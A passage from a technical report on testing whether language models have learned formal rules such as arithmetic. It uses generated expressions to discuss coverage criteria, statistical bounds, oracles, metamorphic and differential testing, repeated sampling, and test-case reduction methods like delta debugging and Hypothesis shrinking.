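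The analogy with lines of code is weak because most neurons contribute to many computations, and a fault may lie in how strongly neurons act together rather than in one neuron that the tests failed to activate. A model could activate the same neurons for `-3` and `--3` but evaluate only one of them correctly. A test set can also raise its neuron coverage just by containing longer expressions, because a language model computes an output for every neuron at every token, and each extra token gives each neuron another chance to pass the threshold.

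Experiments on image classifiers suggest that pursuing neuron coverage can even make a test set worse. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified existing attack algorithms to produce inputs with higher coverage. The resulting test sets found fewer defects, contained less natural-looking inputs, and skewed the networks' predictions towards particular classes.

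There is little evidence on neuron coverage in language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) found clear differences in neuron coverage between ordinary questions and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Neuron coverage therefore responds to some kinds of unusual input and might help detect attacks. But it isn't a guide to missing rules, because an input can produce unusual activity in the network and still get the right answer. In October 2026, *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* described the use of these criteria on language models as largely unexplored. For now, counting combinations in the grammar is the better choice, because a tester can say what a missing combination means.

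### What a run of passes shows

Suppose a model answers all 300 generated expressions correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)^300. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of passes, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes.

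The calculation assumes that the tester draws the inputs independently, and its bound applies only to inputs from the same generator. For example, if the doubled-minus model fails on two in every thousand school exercises, it has a 55% chance of passing 300 of them in a row. The 1% bound on its failure rate for those exercises would then be correct, even though the model lacks the rule.

Even a very large sample can miss part of a grammar. Bettscheider built a grammar that accepts any text, but put the branch for arbitrary text more than ten expansions deep. He then used the samplers of five published tools to generate a million inputs from it. Every input consisted only of digits, because each sampler limits its depth and completes the tree before reaching that branch. Since numbers are valid JSON, the usual accuracy test gave the grammar perfect precision as a description of JSON.

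One remedy is to combine the bound with a coverage criterion and collect passes separately for each item on the list. With 300 passes for each of the small grammar's 66 2-paths, every 2-path gets its own bound of 1%, but each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% sure that all 66 hold, the tester needs about 715 passes per 2-path, or about 47,000 in total if each test counts towards only one 2-path.

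*STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", offers a way to estimate how much remains unseen, based on the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The tester sorts inputs or program behaviours into species and counts how often each occurs. If n inputs have produced f_1 species that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is roughly f_1 / n, an estimate Good and Turing developed in the 1940s. If many species have occurred only once, there are probably many more to find.

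For arithmetic expressions, a species could be the shape of an expression with the digits left blank, so that `2 * --3` and `7 * --1` belong together. If 400 shapes occur exactly once in a sample of 1,000 expressions, there is about a 40% chance that the next expression has a new shape. A related formula, f_1² / (2 × f_2), estimates how many shapes are still missing, where f_1 and f_2 are the numbers of shapes seen exactly once and exactly twice. If 20 shapes occur exactly twice, the estimate is 4,000. This is only a lower bound, and the true number is infinite because expressions can grow without limit.

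The estimate depends heavily on what the tester counts as a species. If species were defined by the last digit of the expression, a few dozen inputs would cover all ten and the estimate would fall to zero. Like the 1% bound, the estimate only predicts what the same generator will produce next. A language model can also treat inputs of the same species differently. It might answer `2 * --3` correctly and `7 * --1` wrongly, perhaps because the first appeared in its training data.

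### A guarantee for machines with few states

In one setting, a finite number of tests can prove that a system is right on infinitely many inputs. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, described a method for doing this with finite-state machines, now called the W-method. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, and each time it reads a symbol, it gives an output and moves to its next state. A machine that reads a string of plus and minus signs and reports the overall sign so far needs just two states, positive and negative.

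The method requires the correct machine, which has n states, and assumes that the system under test is also a deterministic machine, with at most m states. Each test has a first part that leads the machine to a particular state and may try one input there, a middle part containing any sequence of up to m − n symbols, and a final part that distinguishes the states. The middle part is there to reveal states that the correct machine doesn't have. If the system passes every test, it agrees with the correct machine on every string, however long.

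For the sign machine, a single `+` distinguishes the two states because the output is "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. If the system has at most two states, the method needs only five tests: `+`, `++`, `-+`, `-++` and `--+`. The doubled-minus model fails `--+`. A model that fails only on runs of exactly ten minus signs passes all five, since it uses extra states to count the run.

Raising the limit on the number of states by one roughly doubles the number of tests, because there are two input symbols. A limit of twelve states requires 6,143 tests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each additional state would multiply the number of tests by about 50,000.

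The guarantee doesn't usefully carry over to language models. A finite-state machine can't handle full arithmetic with brackets, because the brackets can nest to any depth, although a tester could cap the depth. The bigger obstacle is m. A model with a fixed limit on its input is technically a finite machine, but nearly every text within that limit might put it in a different state, so no practical test set could cover them all. Without a believable limit on m, a tester has only statistical evidence. The theory is still a useful source of test designs, and some studies of whether models track the state of a game or a route use automata this way.

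### Many functions fit the same cases

The problem also has a philosophical version. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Kripke (1982) imagines someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57. When asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person always meant "quus", a function that equals the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise equals 5. If so, the answer should have been 5, and all the person's past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus.

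It is easy to prove that, for any finite test set, some function gives the right answer on every tested input and a wrong one on some other input. The model that fails only on runs of ten minus signs computes a function of this kind, and however many tests we add, a model could still fail on an input we haven't tested. Kripke's sceptic makes the stronger claim that even complete knowledge of the person's past and mental life would reveal no fact that makes "plus" the right interpretation.

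An obvious reply is that the person meant plus because they would have given the sum if asked. Kripke objects that some numbers are too large for anyone to add in a lifetime, so the person has no disposition to answer those questions correctly. He also objects that people make systematic mistakes, and a theory based on what they would answer would make those mistakes part of what they meant. Defenders answer that the relevant disposition is what the person would do under ideal conditions, with enough time and memory and no slips. Kripke responds that nobody can specify those conditions without already assuming that the person means plus.

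Someone who says that a language model has learned the rule but ran out of tokens is appealing to ideal conditions, and can excuse any failure that way. This report therefore includes stated limits on length and effort in its definition of rule competence. The tester sets these limits before seeing the results, and a failure within them counts against the model.

Another reply appeals to simplicity, since quus has an arbitrary exception and plus doesn't. Kripke objects that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about, which the sceptic denies. David Lewis's work from the 1980s supports a stronger version of the reply, on which some functions are objectively more natural than others and are therefore better candidates for what people mean. Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about what people mean. In his solution,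 people count as meaning plus when their answers agree with those of their community.

A tester can leave most of this dispute open. The task specifies which function is correct, so the tester doesn't need to work out what the model "means" by a plus sign. The tester still has to determine which function the model computes, but the objection to simplicity is much weaker here because the model has a definite output, or at least definite output probabilities, for every input it can accept.

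Simplicity alone is still an unreliable guide to which function a model has learned. Ignoring a doubled minus is a simple heuristic too, and ordinary training data would rarely penalise it. An exception for runs of exactly ten minus signs is far less plausible, since nothing in ordinary data would teach it. A tester can't rule out every function that fits the tested cases, but can list in advance the heuristics that the training data would plausibly support and choose inputs that each one gets wrong.

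## Deciding whether the model's answer is correct

An input that a heuristic gets wrong is useful only if the tester can recognise the wrong answer. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call the difficulty of telling correct outputs from incorrect ones the oracle problem, and point out that major advances in generating test inputs have done nothing to solve it. In their terms, an oracle is sound if every output it accepts is correct, so an unsound oracle misses failures. It is complete if it accepts every correct output, so an incomplete oracle reports failures that never happened.

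Miller and his co-authors checked only for crashes and hangs, which misses nearly every wrong output. That check would be useless for a language model, because a model that gets `2 * --3` wrong still returns an ordinary-looking number.

### Computing the answer

The strongest oracle is a program that computes the right answer, such as an interpreter for the language under test. Python works for the small arithmetic grammar because it evaluates `2 * --3` as 6. A C compiler would reject the same expression because C treats `--` as an instruction to subtract one from a variable. For programming languages, the K framework can build an interpreter from a formal definition of the language. For puzzles, a solver can compute the answer and also identify puzzles that have no solution, so that the model isn't marked wrong for failing to solve them.

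A reference program can also handle tasks with many right answers. If the task is to write an expression whose value is 6, the tester evaluates whatever the model writes, and both `2 * 3` and `1 + 5` pass.

Evaluating the derivation tree directly can give the wrong expected answer. In the small grammar, a sum expands into a term, a plus sign and another expression, so `9 + 4 + 3` groups as `9 + (4 + 3)`. This grouping doesn't change the result for addition. But if the tester adds subtraction in the same form, `9 - 4 - 3` groups as `9 - (4 - 3)`, which is 8, while the usual convention gives 2. The grammar still defines the right set of strings, but every model that follows the convention would fail the test.

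### Starting from a known answer

A generator can also start from the answer and build the input around it, so that nobody has to evaluate the finished expression. It might start with 6, write `2 * 3`, then replace the 3 with `--3`, which has the same value. This is most useful when a problem is easier to make than to solve, such as factoring the product of two large primes. Keysers and colleagues generated questions about films that also came with their answers, because the same derivation produced each question and its database query.

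The recorded answer is reliable only if each replacement preserves the value of the whole expression. Replacing the 3 in `2 * 3` with `1 + 2` without brackets gives `2 * 1 + 2`, which equals 4, but the recorded answer is still 6. The method can also skew the sample. If the generator always starts from a single digit, every answer is a single digit, and a model can improve its score by favouring small numbers.

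### Comparing several systems

Differential testing doesn't require a known answer. The tester gives the same input to several systems that should agree, and a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. The classic case is Csmith, which generates C programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had each generated program print a checksum of its variables when it finished, then compared the checksums across several compilers. With three or more compilers, a majority vote indicated which was faulty.

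Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. The total later passed 400. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC compiled a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

This only works if each program has one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, which leave a program without a defined meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options. Csmith has to avoid all of these or make sure they can't affect the checksum.

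The systems also have to make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They say this is because most of the bugs are in code that works on a compiler's internal version of the program, which differs a lot between compilers.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

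Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, all the models that give the true answer are marked wrong and agree with one another. But such errors probably don't explain most of the agreement, because in the larger set every pair of models agreed more often than chance, including weak models that miss many questions where the key is right.

Taking a majority vote among models isn't a reliable way to find the correct answer either. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right 80% of the time, would produce a correct majority on 99.6% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen real models was right on 84.3%, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. The models that got a question wrong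 picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Comparing models' answers is an easy way to find inputs worth checking, but a poor way to decide which answer is correct. On the arithmetic grammar, two models with the doubled-minus flaw will both answer −6 to `2 * --3`. If a third model has learned the rule and answers 6, a majority vote will mark it as faulty. Using one language model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepts the wrong answers they share.

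### Relations between answers

A metamorphic relation states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed using such relations to get more information from tests that had passed. In one example, a faulty program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly finds 25 in sixth place, so it should find 18 in fifth place and 40 in seventh, but it reports that neither is in the list.

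Another of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. Checking that no shorter route exists is hard in a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, and checking this takes only one more run.

Here are four relations for the arithmetic grammar, with the answers of the model that ignores doubled minus signs:

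| Change to the input | Expected effect | Answer before | Answer after | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two factors | None | `2 * --3` → −6 | `--3 * 2` → −6 | Satisfied |
| Negate the whole expression | Sign flips | `2 * --3` → −6 | `-(2 * --3)` → 6 | Satisfied |
| Bracket the inner negation | None | `2 * --3` → −6 | `2 * -(-3)` → 6 | Violated |
| Add a minus sign to a factor | Sign flips | `--3` → −3 | `---3` → −3 | Violated |

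The model satisfies the first two relations although all four of its answers are wrong. The last two relations expose the flaw because each changes the length of a run of minus signs. A tester therefore needs some idea of the likely heuristic to choose a relation that will catch it. A violation also doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the last row, the first answer is wrong, since `---3` is −3.

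A model that answers 0 to everything satisfies all four relations. It even satisfies the stronger relations that the answer to a sum is the sum of the answers to its parts, and likewise for products. But it fails the simplest direct test, because it answers 0 when given `7`.

The tester can close this gap by also testing the digits directly. To check `2 * --3`, the tester asks for the values of `2`, `3`, `-3`, `--3` and the whole expression. The last answer must be 6 if both digits are right, each minus sign flips the sign of the answer, and the last answer is the product of the answers to `2` and `--3`. This gives a sound oracle, but the tester must query every part of the expression and do the same arithmetic as a calculator. Metamorphic relations are more attractive when no calculator exists.

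### False alarms in natural language

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. It used these to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now several generations old, on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things mentioned in a text. The inputs came from existing datasets, not a grammar.

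Each of the 561,267 tests compared a model's answers to an original input and a changed version. The models violated the expected relation between the two answers 18% of the time on average, with rates from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. The rate was 12% for answering questions and 32% for naming relations. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models, at 14%.

The datasets had answer keys, so Cho and colleagues could also check how often the model's answer to the original input was correct:

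| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

Nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers satisfied the relation, so a tester without the answer key would have missed them. The "wrong" column is somewhat too large, because the answer key for the relation-naming task allows only one answer where several may be right. But on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which has only three possible answers, the undetected share is even higher, about 79%. The 11% of tests in which only the relation failed include real errors on the changed input that the answer key couldn't reveal.

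The researchers then examined 937 violations by hand (967 according to one passage of the paper) and judged about 62% of them to be real errors. They picked up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with few violations counted as much as one with thousands. The 62% is therefore an average over kinds of test, and the share of real errors among all the violations could be quite different. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a shorter paper about the software, reports that false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

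The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little. Under one relation, a misspelling shouldn't affect the answer, but the software turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. Synonyms can cause false alarms too, since replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review shouldn't change a label of "positive" but could reasonably raise a score on a numerical scale. Hermes 2, one of the models under test, also generated many of the harder changes to the test inputs, such as paraphrases.

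Comparing the outputs caused further false alarms. For free-text answers, the software used a smaller language model to score how similar two answers were, and treated them as equivalent if the score was above 0.8. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, acknowledges that this score effectively becomes part of the oracle. The software often failed to match different ways of saying "unknown", which accounted for 31% of the false alarms in question answering. A model might also correctly describe Charles II's relation to Charles I as "son" one time and "successor" the next.

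None of this can happen with an exact relation such as x² = (−x)², because changing x to −x is a precise operation and two numbers are either equal or not. An exact relation can still miss errors, but it can raise a false alarm only if the tester has stated it wrongly.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, found 70 studies that apply metamorphic testing to language models. Some of these studies make exact changes to the input. In one by Sarker and co-authors, models had trouble writing consistent code when a formula in the prompt was rewritten in an equivalent form. Zheng and colleagues warn that metamorphic testing will miss a model that confidently repeats the same false claim in every version of a question. The first two relations in the arithmetic table have this problem.

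### Ambiguous tasks, misread answers and faulty references

Even with an exact oracle, a tester can score correct answers as wrong, for example because the task may allow more than one reading. If the grammar included division, `7 / 2` could be 3.5 or 3, and `-7 / 2` could be −3.5, −3 or −4, depending on whether the language keeps fractions and how it rounds. The tester can state the convention in the prompt or, like Csmith, generate only inputs on which the possible readings agree. The second option is safer for testing whether a model has learned the rule, because an unfamiliar convention in the prompt adds a separate difficulty.

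The program that extracts the answer from the model's reply can also introduce errors. If it takes the first number, it will read "2 times 3 is 6" as 2, and if it takes the last, it will read "6, because --3 is 3" as 3. Some models write negative numbers with a typographic minus sign instead of a hyphen. A program that recognizes only the hyphen will read −6 as 6, and so mark the doubled-minus model correct when it answers −6 to `2 * --3`.

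Such errors are especially damaging if they affect one group of inputs more than the other. Suppose the program misreads 1% of replies to typical inputs and 6% of replies to atypical ones, perhaps because the model writes longer explanations for odd-looking expressions. A model with perfect answers would then appear five percentage points worse on atypical inputs. The tester should read a sample of replies from both groups by hand and count unreadable replies separately from wrong ones.

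The reference program can also be wrong, especially on unusual inputs, and a correct answer from the model would then be marked wrong. Errors in a well-tested compiler are unlikely to explain a large gap in accuracy. When Yang and colleagues compiled a million random programs, every version of GCC they tried mistranslated fewer than one in 2,000. The risk is greater with an interpreter written for one experiment. Running a second, independently written interpreter and checking every disagreement by hand will find most of the errors, as long as the two don't share a mistake.

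### How often to ask

A language model usually chooses each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Zheng and colleagues note that software and hardware details can cause some variation even if the model always takes the most probable token. The model therefore has some probability s of answering a given input correctly, and a single reply gives only a rough estimate of s.

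Suppose a model has learned the rule but slips 10% of the time, so s is 0.9. If the tester asks 1,000 questions once each, the model fails about 100. If the tester asks each question five times and counts a pass when at least three replies are correct, the model fails only about nine. A model that uses a heuristic and gets the answer right 10% of the time by luck would still fail 99% of these questions. Five repeats are therefore enough to separate occasional slips from a consistent error. The two are much harder to tell apart when s is near one half, where estimating s to within ten percentage points can take nearly a hundred repeats.

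The pass threshold strongly affects the results. If one correct reply in ten counts as a pass, a model that picks the sign at random on `2 * --3` will pass 99.9% of the time. If all ten must be correct, a model that makes a mistake 10% of the time will fail 65% of the questions. Requiring a majority is a reasonable compromise for deciding whether a model has the rule, though it overstates how reliable the model is for someone who asks only once. The tester should choose the threshold and the number of repeats before seeing any results.

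The wrong replies also help show why the model failed. The same wrong answer, such as −6, in eight of ten replies suggests a heuristic, while eight different wrong answers suggest slips in the calculation. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reports that a model that does badly on a question doesn't always spread its replies across the options.

Repeating questions doesn't help much with estimating the overall failure rate. Asking 1,000 different questions once each gives a more precise average than asking 100 questions ten times each, because repeats of a question share whatever makes it easy or hard. It makes sense to measure the rate with single replies and save repeats for the inputs that fail.

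Repeating a test also can't reveal a fault in the oracle. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 of their failing tests nine more times. Counting the first run, 62% failed in at least six of ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real errors recurred in every run, but so did 23% of the false alarms. For false alarms caused by a badly changed input, the share was 46%, since each run used the same bad input.

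### Which tasks have an exact answer

The strongest oracles all rely on a formal specification, which gives every valid input either a correct answer or a test that an answer must pass. A program can then check the model's answers, and the tester can generate as many inputs as the budget allows, including ones that no person has ever seen. An answer key written by people is hard to extend to such inputs, and people may well disagree about the strangest ones.

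Few tasks come with a formal specification. Barr and colleagues observe that most testers in industry have to work without one, and that specifications soon fall out of date where they exist. Arithmetic, program execution, database queries and logic puzzles have formal specifications, but people also constantly use language models for tasks that don't, such as summarising a report, giving advice and judging the tone of a review. A model that follows the rules of arithmetic on every generated expression may still rely on shortcuts when it summarises, and a grammar-based test can't detect this. Terragni sees code as a promising middle ground, because a tester can compile and run a model's program even when many different programs would be acceptable.

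A tester can also put a formal problem into everyday language, for example by generating word problems with known answers. But English has no fixed convention for grouping. "Twice the sum of three and four plus one" is 15 if the doubling stops at "four" and 16 if it covers the whole phrase. A generator that built the sentence from one reading would record that answer and mark the other wrong.

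## Reducing a failure to its smallest form

When a model gets a generated expression of forty symbols wrong, the tester can't tell which part caused the error. The expression may contain a doubled minus, a product of two negative numbers and four levels of brackets, or the model may just have slipped in a long calculation. If twenty features look suspicious, any of 190 pairs could be the cause. The generated programs that Thimmaiah and colleagues gave to language models pose the same problem on a larger scale. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) describes a random test of ordinary software that failed on a search tree with 31 nodes, only one of which mattered.

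To find which parts of a failing input matter, every shrinking method makes a simpler version, tests it, keeps it if it still fails, and repeats. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the simpler versions. With a language model, each test takes at least one query, and the oracle has to compute a new correct answer each time, because simplifying an input can change its value, as when `2 * --3` becomes `--3`.

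### Trying simpler versions in order

Users of QuickCheck, a testing library for Haskell, write a function that lists simpler versions of any input. As *QuickerCheck* (Krook, Smallbone and colleagues, 2023) describes, the library tries these versions in order, moves to the first one that still fails, and repeats the process with that version's list. It stops when nothing on the list fails, and it never goes back to try the versions it skipped. Users therefore tend to list the versions with the most removed first.

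For arithmetic, the list could contain each operand of a sum or product on its own, then the same expression with one part simplified. For example, `-4 + 2 * --3` equals 2, but the model that treats a run of minus signs as one minus answers −10. It gets `-4` right and `2 * --3` wrong, so the search moves to `2 * --3`. It then gets `2` right and `--3` wrong. Removing a sign gives `-3`, which passes. With smaller digits, `--0` passes because the sign of zero makes no difference, but `--1` fails. Nothing simpler than `--1` fails, so the search ends there.

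The result is only a local minimum. Suppose the search starts from `----5`, which the model evaluates as −5 instead of 5. Removing one sign gives `---5`, which the model gets right, so a search that removes one sign at a time can't get below four signs. It finishes at `----1`, and the tester might conclude that the model fails on runs of four when two are enough to cause the failure.

### Delta debugging

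Delta debugging needs no list from the user and no knowledge of the input's structure. In *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) applied it to a crash in the Mozilla web browser and cut 95 user actions to the three needed to trigger it. They also cut 896 lines of HTML to the one line that caused a failure.

Their algorithm, ddmin, works as follows:

1. Cut the input into n pieces, starting with n = 2.
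2. Test each piece alone. If one fails, continue with that piece and go back to n = 2.
3. Otherwise, test the input with each piece removed in turn. If one of these versions fails, continue with it and lower n by one, though never below 2.
4. Otherwise, double n, up to the point where each piece is a single character. If single characters have already been tried, stop.

Here is a run on the same expression, written without spaces:

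| Current input | Pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `-4+2*--3` | `-4+2`, `*--3` | The first piece passes and the second isn't valid |
| `-4+2*--3` | `-4`, `+2`, `*-`, `-3` | Removing `-4` leaves `+2*--3`, which fails |
| `+2*--3` | `+2`, `*-`, `-3` | Nothing shorter fails |
| `+2*--3` | Single characters | Removing `+` leaves `2*--3`, which fails |
| `2*--3` | Single characters | Nothing shorter fails, so the run stops |

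Strings such as `*--3` have no correct answer, so the algorithm counts them as unresolved and discards them. A parser can detect them without querying the model.

The result, `2*--3`, is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single character makes the failure disappear. Removing `2` leaves `*--3`, and removing `*` leaves `2--3`, which the small grammar doesn't allow because it has no subtraction. The shorter input `--3` also fails, but to reach it the algorithm would have had to remove `2*` in one step, and none of its cuts removed exactly those two characters.

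Reduction methods can perform very differently on large inputs. Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026), in *AutoDidact*, ran a version of delta debugging on a 95-kilobyte C program that crashed a compiler. After 232,803 tests it stopped at 45,061 bytes, unable to remove any single byte. Their tool, which infers where the units of the input begin and end, reduced the same program to 151 bytes in 3,023 tests.

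### Cutting along the derivation tree

A reducer with a grammar can remove whole units from the start. Hierarchical delta debugging (HDD) applies delta debugging to the derivation tree one level at a time, beginning at the root, so each deletion removes complete subtrees.

Perses, another tree-based reducer, goes further in keeping its candidates grammatical. It replaces a subtree with a smaller one of the same kind from inside it (Gopinath, Kampmann and colleagues, 2020, *Abstracting Failure-Inducing Inputs*). In `-4 + 2 * --3`, the part after the plus is itself an `expr`, so it can replace the whole expression. Within `2 * --3`, the `--3` is a `term`, so it can replace the product. The only candidates left are `-3` and `3`, which both pass, so Perses stops at `--3` after trying four different candidates, all valid. It also gets past the trap in `----5`, because it can replace a factor with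 one two levels further down.

Kumbhakern and Gopinath measured the benefit on a 49-byte fragment of C, with a simulated compiler that crashed on any call to a function named `trace`. Deleting characters took 111 tests, 103 of them on code that didn't compile, and left 36 bytes. Deleting whole tokens took 58 tests and left 34 bytes. When the reducer also used information about which brackets belonged together, it needed 47 tests and left 25 bytes. Shortening a variable's name everywhere at once then brought the fragment down to 17 bytes.

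### Shrinking the generator's choices

A tree-based reducer can still produce a division by zero or an undeclared variable. Hypothesis, a testing library for Python, avoids this by shrinking the random choices that produced the input instead of the input itself. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) describes how Hypothesis records those choices as a sequence of bits, simplifies the sequence, and reruns the generator on the result. It picks shorter sequences over longer ones and uses dictionary order to choose between sequences of equal length.

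Their example is a generator of binary trees that reads a 1 as "branch in two" and a 0 as "stop here". The program under test crashes if the two sides of any branch differ in height by more than one. Hypothesis starts from a failing sequence of 25 bits. Replacing stretches with zeros shortens it to 15 bits and then to `1011000`. Swapping two bits gives `1010100`, the smallest sequence that produces an unbalanced tree.

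Hypothesis shrinks a failure only to inputs the generator could have produced, so if the generator never divides by zero, the shrunken input won't either. This also helps with generators that start from a known answer, because rerunning the generator produces a new answer along with the new input. Deleting characters would change the expression but keep the old answer.

The drawback is that the result can't be smaller than the generator's smallest output. MacIver and Donaldson compared three reducers on C programs from Csmith that exposed compiler bugs. The programs averaged 1,964 bytes. Hypothesis cut them to 812 bytes, delta debugging to 345, and C-Reduce, which is designed for C, to 120. Every Csmith program includes about 410 bytes of fixed code that Hypothesis can't remove. On generated Python programs, which averaged 417 bytes, all three reducers got down to between 71 and 76 bytes.

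### How close shrinking gets to the true minimum

Keles and colleagues compared QuickCheck with two Haskell libraries that shrink through the generator, Hedgehog and Falsify. They used 167 tasks with planted bugs, taken from two kinds of search tree and from implementations of two small formal languages, the simply typed lambda calculus and System F<:. For 143 of the tasks, an exhaustive search found the smallest failing input. They then counted the tree edits between each library's result and that minimum.

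With generators that build only valid inputs, QuickCheck's results were closest to the minimum on both kinds of search tree and on System F<:, where they were typically 60 edits closer than Hedgehog's and 52 closer than Falsify's. But on the lambda calculus, Falsify produced the smallest results. When the generator instead made random inputs and threw away the invalid ones, few large inputs survived, so there was much less to shrink. Shrinking brought those results closer to the minimum by a median of three to nine edits, depending on the workload, compared with 18 to 98 for the generators that built valid inputs directly.

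QuickCheck was also usually the fastest, but this may not carry over to language models. The planted bugs were in small programs that ran almost instantly, so the libraries' overhead took up much of the time. With a language model, the number of queries matters far more than this overhead. Among valid-by-construction inputs, 26% to 56% of Hedgehog's candidates still triggered the bug, compared with 5% to 12% of QuickCheck's and 2% to 3% of Falsify's. However, some of QuickCheck's wasted candidates were invalid, and a tester with a parser could remove those without querying the model. The comparison may favour QuickCheck in other ways, since the generators were adapted from ones written for it and edit distance resembles the way QuickCheck measures size.

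### Failures that change their cause

A reducer keeps any candidate that fails, whatever the reason, so the shrunk input may fail for a different reason from the original. This is called slippage. Suppose the model that mishandles doubled minuses also gets 8 × 7 wrong and answers 54 to `-8 * -7`. Deleting `8 *` leaves `--7`, which fails because of the doubled minus. The tester would then blame the doubled minus for the original error, even though `-8 * -7` doesn't contain one.

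In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use delta debugging to study why models refuse requests. They warn that different parts of the same request can trigger a refusal through different mechanisms. They treat the fragment that remains after reduction as enough to cause a refusal, not as the unique root cause of the original one.

In ordinary software, a tester can limit slippage by requiring every candidate to crash at the same place in the code. A language model's wrong answer has no such location, but a tester can check whether the shrunk pattern appears in the original input, which would catch the error with `-8 * -7`. The tester can also change only that pattern in the original and ask again. Replacing `--3` with `3` in `-4 + 2 * --3` leaves the correct answer at 2, so if the model now answers correctly, the doubled minus was at least part of the cause.

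A tester who suspects a particular heuristic can apply a stricter test by writing the heuristic as a short program and keeping a candidate only if the model's wrong answer matches the program's output. For `-8 * -7`, the doubled-minus heuristic gives the correct answer, 56, so it can't explain the model's 54. The tester should first reduce the failure without this check, because the check hides failures with any other cause.

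### Shrinking when the answers vary

The algorithms above assume that an input either always fails or never does, but a language model can make random errors on an input it usually gets right. Suppose this happens 10% of the time, and the reducer tries 50 candidates that no longer contain the cause of the original failure. If it runs each candidate once, about five will appear to fail, and the chance of at least one false failure is 99.5%. One false failure can be enough to mislead a greedy search, because the search moves to that candidate and can then continue only through more random errors. It might end at `7`, which the model gets right 90% of the time.

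Requiring at least eight failures in ten runs almost eliminates the problem. A candidate with a 10% error rate reaches that threshold about once in 2.7 million attempts. This takes ten times as many queries, or 500 for the 50 candidates. A tester can avoid about two thirds of them by stopping at the third correct reply, since eight failures are then impossible. Candidates with a 10% error rate reach that point after 3.3 replies on average.

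The threshold also rejects some real failures. A candidate that makes the model fail 90% of the time passes the threshold in 93% of attempts, so the reducer only occasionally stops with a slightly larger input than necessary. A candidate that makes the model fail 70% of the time passes in only 38% of attempts. A flaw this irregular needs a lower threshold and more runs.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) use a safeguard that needs less computation in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, their work on shortening prompts. They rerun any candidate that seems to preserve the behaviour of interest, and count it as unresolved if the second result differs. In the arithmetic example, requiring two failures out of two would cut the expected number of false failures from 5 to 0.5. Zhou and colleagues instead have the model always choose its most probable next token. This makes most results repeatable,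 but a repeatable answer can still be an error that the model would rarely make under other settings.

More runs per candidate don't help if the 10% error rate comes from consistent errors rather than random ones. The model may always get one candidate in ten wrong, for reasons unrelated to the original failure. Those candidates will fail every run, so the reducer will accept one of them and end up reducing a different failure.

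Repeated runs can also distinguish a missing rule from the effects of length. If a model errs independently on 2% of operations, it gets an expression with forty operations wrong about 55% of the time, and one with three operations wrong about 6% of the time. The long expression has about a 10% chance of failing in at least eight of ten runs, so requiring that many failures removes most such cases before shrinking begins. If the model fails reliably only above a certain length, shrinking stalls near that length whatever the reducer deletes. Long failures that all shrink to three or four symbols therefore suggest a heuristic, while failures that stall at thirty suggest a performance limit.

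### What reduction has shown about language models

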